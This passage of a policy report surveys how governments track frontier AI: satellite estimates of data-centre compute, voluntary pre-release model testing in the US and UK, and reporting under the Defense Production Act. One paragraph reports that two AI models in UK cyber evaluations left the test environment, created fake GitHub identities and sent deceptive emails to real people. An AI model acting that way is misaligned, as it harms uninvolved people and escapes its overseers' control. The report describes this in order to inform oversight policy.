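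Other analysts start with chip production. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* traced much of Huawei's AI chip output in 2024 and 2025 to a stockpile of unpackaged chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Epoch AI found that the main constraint in 2026 was high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips. It estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

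### Data centres from above

A large AI data centre is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish one from a warehouse: cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show land clearing and new roofs. To count the fans on a cooling unit, analysts buy commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

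The cooling equipment matters most because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which lets it estimate a unit's capacity from its type, size and number of fans. It then calculates

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computers. The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies.

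Analysts can check these estimates against permits where local authorities publish them. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the model estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling for one building, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit document. Air-quality permits list diesel generators and their power, since generators pollute. Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI first estimated a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned that it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

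Satellite images can also correct official figures, or at least raise questions about them. When campaign groups sued xAI, SpaceX's AI business, in April 2026, they believed it was running 33 gas turbines at Southaven, Mississippi. The state regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in images from mid-May. Some of the extra turbines may have arrived after the regulator's count.

Epoch AI's database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The rest includes many sites below 100 MW and sites in places where authorities publish no permits, and it may include some very large sites. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* cites a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed person, that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a 1 GW data centre filled with Chinese chips and had switched on part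 of it.

### Huawei's Horinger site and Colossus 2

In November 2026 Epoch AI compared Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with Colossus 2, the world's largest by computing capacity. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated that Horinger had about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

The analysts first worked out which buildings held AI chips. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the northern zone had far fewer cooling towers. Modern AI servers have more than ten times the industry's average power density, so the analysts excluded that zone. The cooling model estimated a combined IT power of 286 MW for the four remaining buildings. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports two cross-checks: a 304 MW substation and 230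 MW of backup generators.

The analysts then looked for signs that the buildings were running. Some images showed water vapour above a cooling tower or coloured "ghosts" on the fans. The ghosts appear because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different instant, so a moving blade shows up in several places. Three buildings were operating by 18 August. For the fourth, they relied on a local government notice of completion in September and allowed three months to install servers.

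Cooling equipment shows how much power a building could use, but some of the racks inside may be empty. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) therefore multiplied the 286 MW capacity by 76%, the reported rack occupancy rate for the surrounding development zone. The result was about 216 MW, of which 170 MW was in operation.

No image shows which chips are inside. The analysts assumed Huawei installs chips four months after it sells them, and used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which models would have been available for each building. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Huawei's disclosures imply that a 910C performs at about 0.76 H100e, so the 910Cs provide roughly 80,000 H100e and the 910Bs bring the total to about 81,000. By this estimate, Horinger had taken about 11% of the 907,000 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March, a share the analysts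 considered plausible.

The evidence for Colossus 2 was much better. SpaceX's filing described two clusters of 110,000 processors each and a next phase of at least 220,000 more. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) concluded that this next phase was running by mid-June, because the site by then had cooling for about 850 MW and generating capacity for about 900 MW.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
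| IT power in operation | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Chips | About 113,000 Huawei Ascend | About 440,000 Nvidia B200 and B300 |
| Basis for the chip count | Cooling, rack occupancy and estimated sales | Company filing, checked against images |
| Computing capacity | 81,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e |
| Capacity per megawatt | About 480 H100e | About 1,180 H100e |

Horinger has 7.3% of Colossus 2's computing capacity (81,000 divided by 1,112,000). It has 18% of Colossus 2's electric power but gets only about 40% as much computing from each megawatt, and 40% of 18% is about 7%. Much of the gap therefore comes from the chips, and more electricity alone would not close it.

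The 90% confidence interval for Horinger's capacity runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, or 3% to 13% of the central estimate for Colossus 2. That estimate is partly an inference, because it assumes that the last 220,000 processors at Colossus 2 are running. If they were not, its capacity would be half as large, and Horinger would have about 15% as much.

The 7% figure compares only two sites, so it does not measure the gap between the two countries. Cottier and Bye thought that two other Chinese data centres probably matched or slightly exceeded Horinger. They also rank sites by computing capacity rather than power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2 second in November, behind a site in New Carlisle that Amazon built for Anthropic.

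### Released models and public tests

Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. An analyst with the weights can count the parameters, study the design and run tests that the developer did not expect. Government testers have examined Chinese models this way. Chinese companies release the weights of many of their best models. With these weights, outsiders can study the models more closely than the leading American ones, which customers can use only through the developer's own service.

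Outsiders cannot tell from a model's weights how much text or compute went into training it. DeepSeek says in its documentation that it trained its V4-Pro model on more than 32 trillion tokens, and outsiders have to take that figure on trust when they estimate the training compute.

Public tests allow comparisons between developers, but only for models that the testers can use. The Institute for Progress noted that when Epoch AI's tests showed no speed-up in August 2026, Anthropic's own tests already suggested a steeper trend, beginning with its Mythos models.

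### Organised collection

The US intelligence community has tried to automate part of this work. In September 2011 its research agency, IARPA, launched Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE), a multi-year programme to find emerging technologies by having computers read scientific papers and patents (IARPA, 2011). Analysts at the time relied on experts in each field, which was slow and hard to audit. FUSE software was supposed to scan every discipline in several languages and nominate technical areas for closer review, including areas nobody had yet named. IARPA required quantified signs of emergence for each nomination and an argument based on them.

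One of the FUSE research teams, led by the defence company BAE Systems, included three universities and a patent-analysis firm, according to RPI's *Scientists Utilizing New Funding To Develop Computers* (2012). By 2020 IARPA's *Anticipatory Intelligence* page listed FUSE as past research. The programme was based on the assumption that a new technology leaves traces in the published literature as it develops. This was reasonable for AI in 2011, but it is a much weaker assumption for methods that a company develops and uses in secret.

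Dewey Murdick, who managed FUSE, later led Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which does similar work in public. Its Emerging Technology Observatory offers free tools, including a map that groups research papers by their citations and a tracker of companies' AI papers, patents and hiring. CSET's analysts also read Chinese documents. They have tracked the budgets of more than two dozen Chinese government bodies and revealed the construction of a cybersecurity facility in Wuhan.

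China's system is far older and larger. According to CSET, it operates under statutes dating to 1958 and employs about 100,000 people as collectors, analysts and field operatives. They cover all of science and technology, so the figure is a poor measure of the effort devoted to AI. The system helped China develop nuclear weapons, and CSET reports that the country's leaders still rely on it for national decisions. Hannas and Chang (2019) describe round-the-clock monitoring of foreign scientific literature, alongside programmes that send students abroad and invite foreign experts to China. *China's Foreign Technology Wish List* (Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi, 2021) found that China's science diplomats in 52 countries report on breakthroughs and look for investment opportunities for Chinese companies. The Chinese military also buys open-source research and databases from private Chinese companies,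 according to Recorded Future (2023).

CSET argues that Chinese officials turn to public material first, whereas American agencies treat it mainly as support for secret reporting. Language may play a part, because the Chinese word *qingbao* means both "information" and "intelligence". CSET wants the United States to create a National S&T Analysis Center, and considers China's success evidence that such a system can work. The comparison is imperfect because China collects foreign science partly to copy it, so its analysts have customers in industry that an American centre would lack.

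### Enough for most policy, too little for warning

A rough estimate is enough for many decisions because the quantities involved are so large. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argued against letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, on the grounds that three million of them in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until at least 2028. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so if China has 2.7 million H100e, as ChinaTalk's shipment count suggests, the sale would roughly double its stock. If China has 5.6 million, the top of the range from the other method, the sale would still add more than half. An official can disagree with CFR's conclusion, but better data on China's present stock would probably not settle the argument.

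Construction also gives long notice. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building did not operate until June 2025, so anyone watching had 20 months to prepare. Officials can share findings from public sources with legislators, allies and companies, who can check them. The United States has given up some of that advantage. Cheng (2020) complained in *China, Open-Source Information, and Transparency* that researchers could access the government's own open-source collection only on government-approved computers.

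These strengths do not extend to research. If a Chinese developer found training methods three times as efficient as those of its American rivals, Horinger's effective compute would rise from 7% of Colossus 2's to about 22%, but satellite images would not show the change. Analysts also often cannot tell who is using a data centre, or whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. Publication adds further delay. Epoch AI's estimate came out 11 weeks after the August image of Horinger's third working building. That delay hardly matters for a chip policy, but it could make a warning about a dangerous model come too late. Developers have also stopped publishing many of the details that analysts once used.

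Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release, is the strongest evidence against relying on public sources. A good estimate of Anthropic's chips would have suggested months earlier that a more capable model was coming, but it could not have shown how much better that model would be at hacking.

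## Voluntary access to unreleased models and to company data

Voluntary access means that a developer lets officials use a model or look at company records without being legally required to. Officials can learn things this way that satellite images and job advertisements would not show. For example, about a week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, British ministers could tell businesses how good it was at hacking, because Anthropic had let a government institute test it. But this access depends on the developer's continued consent, and the British have found that it also depends on the consent of the US government.

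### From agreement to result

Access begins with a written agreement. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The memoranda provided for early testing and joint research on evaluation, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, but were not legally binding (Jackson, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024).

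In May 2026 the institute's successor, CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the first two agreements, which continue under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. NIST did not name the models or say how many evaluations took place before release.

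The developer gives testers a version of the model, often with safeguards reduced or removed. A public model may refuse almost every request to write attack code. A tester who sees only refusals learns how well the safeguards work, but not what a criminal could do with the model after bypassing them.

CAISI can test models in classified environments, and it needs questions that were not in their training data. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one such test, DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with the centre. It has 600 chemistry questions that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and Scale keeps them private so that developers cannot train on them. About 30 frontier models generally answered half of the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%. The models still answered most of the questions they had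 flagged as potentially dangerous.

CAISI convenes the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of specialists from other agencies who take part in evaluations and give feedback on them. A chemist or a military hacker can judge whether a model's answer would help an attacker, which a general AI tester may not be able to do.

The results go to the government and back to the developer. Under the 2024 agreements, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies and to work on recommendations with its British counterpart, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). The public sees much less. CAISI published assessments of some Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, but in June 2026 the administration reportedly told it to stop issuing public reports, as De Mooy wrote in *Five Questions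 the US Government Should Answer* (2026). In November, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that CAISI had stopped publishing research. By then the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the article feared that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings.

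### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second route for testing, led by an intelligence agency. The White House had postponed a signing planned for 21 May because of concerns about American competitiveness. The final order allowed 30 days for review, down from 90 in the draft, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

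Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of the order, begins with classified tests. The law firm Ropes & Gray sets out how the rest of the process follows from them:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects US government networks, works with other agencies to develop tests of hacking ability. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
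2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. The NSA's director decides, after consulting three other senior officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They might include companies that run critical infrastructure, which could use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems.

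The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come before the public launch. Under Section 3(c), none of this may be read as a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The tests cover only cyber capabilities. A model that could automate much of AI research but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, although it might matter more to a forecaster. The order also left its central term undefined. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified three ways the review could miss risks: major developers might decline to take part, officials might draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review might be too short.

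### The unpublished framework

Agencies had until 1 August to turn the order into a working framework. They finished on time, a White House official told Semafor, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August (Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Forlini reported in *Baffling White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

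Outsiders therefore know its contents only from leaks. The fullest account is by Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, who drew on press reports and on a person familiar with the briefing:

- The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and present national security risks. Nolan's source said that officials had not clearly defined either condition.
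- Officials want a version as close to launch as possible. They do not want early checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the company's own employees have limited access to it.

It is unclear which companies have joined. Nolan reported that the companies at the meeting, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement. The White House announced no agreements afterwards, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Companies that were not at the meeting had to decide whether to opt in to terms they could not read. In September, a coalition from the left and right called for the terms to be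 published, and Stan argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that secrecy favoured the large companies that had seen the text.

The preference for launch-ready models makes the results more accurate, since later training can change what a model can do. But officials who first see a model within weeks of its launch have little time to prepare, and the 30-day window does not apply to models the company never plans to release. CAISI's agreements are more flexible, since they have already led to tests of unreleased models.

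Leaving out open-weight models means their American developers have no clear way to get a government review before release, after which nobody can recall the weights. Some of these developers worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Officials can already test Chinese open-weight models without anyone's permission, but only after release.

### Requests, shutdowns and a change of testers

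The administration began to intervene before its framework was ready. In June it used an export control order to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models for 19 days. It also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, the first time it had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI restricted the model for two weeks. De Mooy says that roughly 100 organisations have approved access and that the government has published no criteria for choosing them.

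Evidence of how the review has worked since August is indirect. In September a senior US official said that US policy was to review every new frontier model before companies shared it with foreign partners (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). That suggests officials regularly get access to models from at least OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsiders don't know how many reviews officials have completed, how long they took or whether any company changed anything as a result. De Mooy wants the government to publish such statistics every year in unclassified form.

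CAISI's place in the new system is uncertain. In May the Commerce Department presented it as the industry's main contact for testing, but a month later the order gave the NSA the power to designate models. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and that CAISI was not part of a White House programme that coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities.

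One argument for putting the NSA in charge is that it has experience of offensive hacking that a standards institute lacks. Representative Lori Trahan, who has proposed a law on frontier AI, argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where outsiders can see and question it. Ropes & Gray warns that foreign developers may not want to hand their models to an American signals intelligence agency, and that their governments may object.

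### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up its institute after the first AI safety summit in 2023, and it too relies on developers to give access voluntarily. Its tests have shaped public policy more visibly than CAISI's have. On 15 April 2026 two ministers wrote to business leaders about its findings on Mythos, which it judged substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. Kendall and Jarvis reported in *AI cyber threats* (2026) that the institute estimated frontier models' cyber capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before.

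Doubling every eight months multiplies a quantity by about 2.8 in a year, while doubling every four months multiplies it by 8. The ministers did not specify what quantity was doubling, so readers could not check the figure or compare it with METR's measurements. They used it to ask companies to take three steps that did not depend on the exact rate: discussing cyber risk at board level, obtaining a basic security certificate and signing up for a free government warning service.

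According to MLex, a senior official at the institute expected open-source models to match the cyber capabilities of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber within months. A bank can plan around such a forecast. If the official is right, restricting Mythos to selected partners gave defenders a few months to prepare.

Testing carries its own risks. Nolan reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during the institute's cyber evaluations in July 2026. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off key safeguards, but it did not fully understand why they had moved beyond the test environment. It attributed the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours and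 began to build new network controls. Policymakers learned something about the models that a sealed test might have missed, but the people affected had not agreed to take part.

Britain's access depends on the company and increasingly on the US government.

| Model | Date | British institute's access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Yes |
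| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | White House asked the companies to wait for US tests |

A minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to Mythos and Fable (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that the institute did not get to test before release (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the institute until American officials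 had reviewed them (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). The administration reportedly dropped the request in October (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

British legislators have struggled to follow these arrangements. In January a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models. Narayan (2026), answering for the government in *Artificial Intelligence*, said it does not give a running commentary on testing. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that its July request for a meeting with the institute was still unconfirmed after almost two months.

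### What testers cannot learn from a model

Even with full access to a finished model, officials learn little about how the developer made it or what it will do next.

| Question | What a test can show | Where the rest of the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model find and exploit software flaws? | Its performance on the tasks set | Records of real use |
| Do its safeguards work? | How it responds to misuse, if testers have the public version too | The company's misuse reports |
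| Can it do AI research? | Scores on research tasks | Records of the work it does inside the company |
| How much compute went into training it? | Very little | Computing logs |
| Which new methods improved it? | Hints at most | Researchers and internal papers |
| What will the company train next? | Nothing | Budgets and training plans |

A tester could have measured GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, for example, but would have struggled to find out what OpenAI disclosed on its European form about where the training data came from.

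Jess Whittlestone, who co-wrote the 2021 monitoring plan, and Nikhil Mulani saw this limit in 2023, in the same week that Britain secured pledges of early access from three leading developers. *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, their paper, recommended a voluntary pilot in which companies would also send the government "training run reports" on capabilities and compute. The capabilities part would cover the model's intended uses, its benchmark scores, and every evaluation the company had run, including those for dangerous abilities such as weapon design. The compute part would cover the number of operations, the training time, the number, type and location of the chips, and how the company had networked them.

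Companies would send a first version of the report before training, ideally at least a month ahead, and fuller versions during training and before and after deployment. Suppose a developer reported in January that it would start a training run in February with ten times the compute of its last one. Officials could begin planning for a more capable model before it existed. With only a 30-day review before release, they might not hear of the model until training had finished.

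Mulani and Whittlestone gave three reasons why access to the model could not replace the reports. Companies run some tests that the government lacks the staff and expertise to repeat, using a model does not reveal everything about it, and reports can arrive before the model is finished. They thought a policy manager and two technical experts could run the pilot. That would have been enough people to read reports from a few companies, but hardly enough to check whether the reports were true.

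Outside evaluators have since shown how much company data can add. METR used internal records to reach its findings on Anthropic's faster progress, and a test of one model could not have replaced those records. But METR is not a government body, and Anthropic gave it access voluntarily. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have said they will embed external evaluators with "employee-like access".

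The accord that six companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026 calls for independent assessments of safety controls. The auditors report to a committee of each company's board, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The commitments do not give officials access to the findings, and the administration has not said how it will monitor whether companies keep their promises.

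### Candour and pressure

Voluntary access is quick to arrange and easy to change. The British warning about Mythos reached businesses within days, and legislators could hardly have written a disclosure rule for a model they had not heard of a fortnight earlier. Companies also give voluntary testers things that are hard to define in law, such as a model with its safeguards removed. They may speak more freely when they do not expect officials to use what they say against them. Supporters of voluntary arrangements hope for this kind of candour, and OpenAI and Anthropic showed it when they took their encryption findings to the US government before telling the public. That is only one case, though, and nobody can count the findings that companies kept to themselves.

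Because cooperation is voluntary, a company can stop cooperating when it has most to hide. It can also cooperate selectively, by submitting a model it expects to raise few concerns and not disclosing a more worrying one. An agency that has tested a company's last five models may come to rely on seeing the sixth, as the British institute presumably did before Mythos 5.1.

Officials can reduce that risk by applying pressure, but this undermines the reason for keeping the system voluntary. If a bad result can delay a launch, a company has less reason to look for dangerous abilities or to hand over its most capable version. Mulani and Whittlestone foresaw this and suggested assuring companies about how the government would use their information, perhaps with protection from legal liability. The Trump administration gave developers reason to expect the opposite when it blocked Anthropic's models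 and restricted GPT-5.6 in the month it launched its voluntary review. De Mooy thinks the companies probably complied because resisting would have hurt them more. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

Secret criteria make the pressure worse, because a company cannot predict when it will face a review or show that officials have treated it unfairly. Ropes & Gray adds that a voluntary scheme that most large companies join can become the standard by which others judge those that stay out. There is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train models to pass or to score just below the threshold, but it does not apply to the categories of ability that trigger a review. De Mooy points out that export controls long used published limits, such as the key length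 of encryption software, while officials kept their methods of assessment classified. She also proposes that a company be free to release its model when the review period ends, unless the government names a legal power to stop it and gives its reasons.

The administration now seems to doubt that voluntary cooperation is enough to learn about accidents. Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that a week later the task force's head, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, said he wanted "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies and that the task force was considering mandatory reports. The task force's recommendations are due by the start of February 2027.

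## Compulsory reports under existing United States federal powers

The US government can already compel AI developers to report on their work, and it did so in January 2024. It used the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to mobilise industry for war. Presidents mostly use the Act to move government orders to the front of a manufacturer's queue or to subsidise the production of scarce goods. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) cites vaccine contracts during the COVID-19 pandemic and support for domestic mining as recent examples. The Act also lets the government demand information, a power the Commerce Department uses for routine surveys of industry.

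### Section 705

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the President require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony from any person, as far as this is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added that the power includes gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Before an inquiry begins, someone with the proper authority must define its scope and purpose, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.

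Presidents have delegated this power to the Commerce Department. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, carries out the surveys. A company that receives a survey must answer it in full by the deadline. BIS considers a reply noncompliant if it gives only totals instead of the requested details, and a non-disclosure agreement with a customer does not excuse noncompliance. BIS may exempt companies that have no physical presence in the United States or have been in business for less than a year.

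If a company does not answer, BIS can issue a subpoena and then ask a federal court to enforce it. Wilful refusal is also a crime, punishable by up to $10,000 in fines, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, so the court order and the possible prison term matter more.

In return, BIS treats every survey answer as confidential. Officials may disclose an answer only if the head of the bureau determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer.

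A typical survey asks about facilities, suppliers, customers, staff, finances and research and development. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Critical Facilities Survey* went to every location where the Defense Security Service had cleared a facility for classified work. After a report to Congress in December 2023, the bureau used the same power to find out how much American telecommunications, car, medical-device and defence companies depended on older types of chip from Chinese manufacturers. Each survey describes an industry at one moment, which is usually enough to find a weak point in a supply chain.

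### The 2024 survey and the proposed rule

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Under Section 4.2, the Commerce Department had to require reports from two groups. The first was companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Models with safeguards against such use still counted. The second group was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster.

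On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. The White House announced that month that Commerce had begun to require reports on the most powerful models, including safety test results. Mondaq links this announcement to the survey. In September, BIS proposed a rule that would have required such reports regularly (Federal Register, 2024).

The rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, to organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. They would have had to notify BIS if they did either of the following, or planned to within six months:

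- train a model with more than 10^26 operations;
- acquire or develop a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, with its machines linked at more than 300 gigabits per second.

BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, with a threshold of 10^23 operations. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. A Chinese company that trained its models in China would not have had to report anything.

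| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notice of activities planned for the next six months | 15 January, April, July and October |
| Answers to BIS's questions | 30 days after the company receives them |
| Corrected version of an incomplete notice or answer | 14 days, repeated until complete |
| Answers to clarifying questions | 7 days, unless BIS grants more time |
| Confirmation that there is nothing to report | Each quarter, for seven quarters after an active one |

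The first notice would have been a short email. BIS would have learned most from its follow-up questions, which had to address four topics:

- current and planned training, and how the company protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company secured them;
- results of red-team tests, in which specialists deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response;
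- anything else that bore on safety, reliability or national security.

BIS was interested in red-team results on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use software to influence real events, or copy itself.

These four subjects were only a minimum, so BIS could also have asked about others. Without changing the rule, it could have requested several of the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues later proposed, such as how a company divides its compute between research activities. A law with a fixed list of items would lack that flexibility. However, companies could not know in advance what they would have to disclose.

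### What the thresholds would have caught

The two thresholds are closely related. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, so a cluster at the threshold of 10^20 has about 100,000 of them (10^20 / 10^15). Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so a training run never reaches the peak. If it achieves 40% of it, the cluster reaches the training threshold in

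10^26 / (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

| Cluster | Peak operations per second | Time to reach 10^26 at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 H100s | 3.2 × 10^19 | 90 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 10^20 | 29 days |
| Colossus 2 (1.1 million H100-equivalents) | 1.1 × 10^21 | 2.6 days |

The smallest cluster in the table is a third of the reportable size, but it could finish a reportable training run within one quarter. A register of large clusters alone would have missed that run, so BIS needed a threshold for training runs as well as one for clusters.

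How much warning BIS got would have depended on when a company decided to start a training run. If a developer had decided in March to start a run on 1 August, the run would have appeared in the notice due on 15 April, and BIS would have had three and a half months to ask questions and read the answers before training started.

Now suppose the developer decides on 20 April to use a 100,000-chip cluster it already has, and starts training on 1 May. Training ends on 30 May, but the next notice is not due until 15 July. Even if BIS sends its questions that day, the answers are not due until 14 August, 11 weeks after training ended. By then the developer could have released the model. On a cluster the size of Colossus 2, a developer could complete about 35 such runs, one after another, between two notices.

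The largest training runs take longer, and developers secure the chips for them months ahead, so a six-month forecast would probably have included most of the runs that mattered. A bigger gap is that the proposal counted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as training but did not specify whether a company should add its operations to those used in pretraining. A developer could use 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and another 6 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, which would exceed the threshold in total but not in either stage. BIS could have closed this gap with a sentence of guidance.

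According to BIS, 10^26 operations was more computation than had been used to train "all or virtually all models in use" in 2024. The largest clusters can now do that much training in a weekend. The order required Commerce to update the thresholds. Without updates, the rule would by 2026 have produced reports on many routine runs and missed some dangerous models because of threshold drift.

### Objections to the rule

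Critics could object that Congress gave the President a way to study the defence industry, and that BIS was using it to supervise commercial AI. Frontier developers sell chatbots and coding tools mainly to civilians. The law firm Hinckley Allen described the proposal as executive action in the absence of federal legislation, and the law firm Skadden (2024) pointed out that it would turn industry surveys into ongoing periodic reports. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Grabow (2026) argues more broadly that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to justify economic intervention. He mainly criticises subsidies, but a survey of commercial AI relies on the same loosely defined term.

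Assistant Secretary Thea Kendler's statement in the announcement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) gave the critics some support. She described "a system to identify capabilities emerging at the frontier of AI research", which sounds more like monitoring a technology than checking whether the armed forces can get what they need.

BIS defended the rule on four grounds, all connected to defence:

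- The government needed to know how many companies could build these models, so that it could decide whether to stimulate development.
- It needed safety and reliability results to judge which models were fit for military equipment, where an error could kill someone.
- It needed details of cybersecurity because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model that the armed forces relied on.
- It needed to know about dangerous capabilities because foreign adversaries or terrorists might use them.

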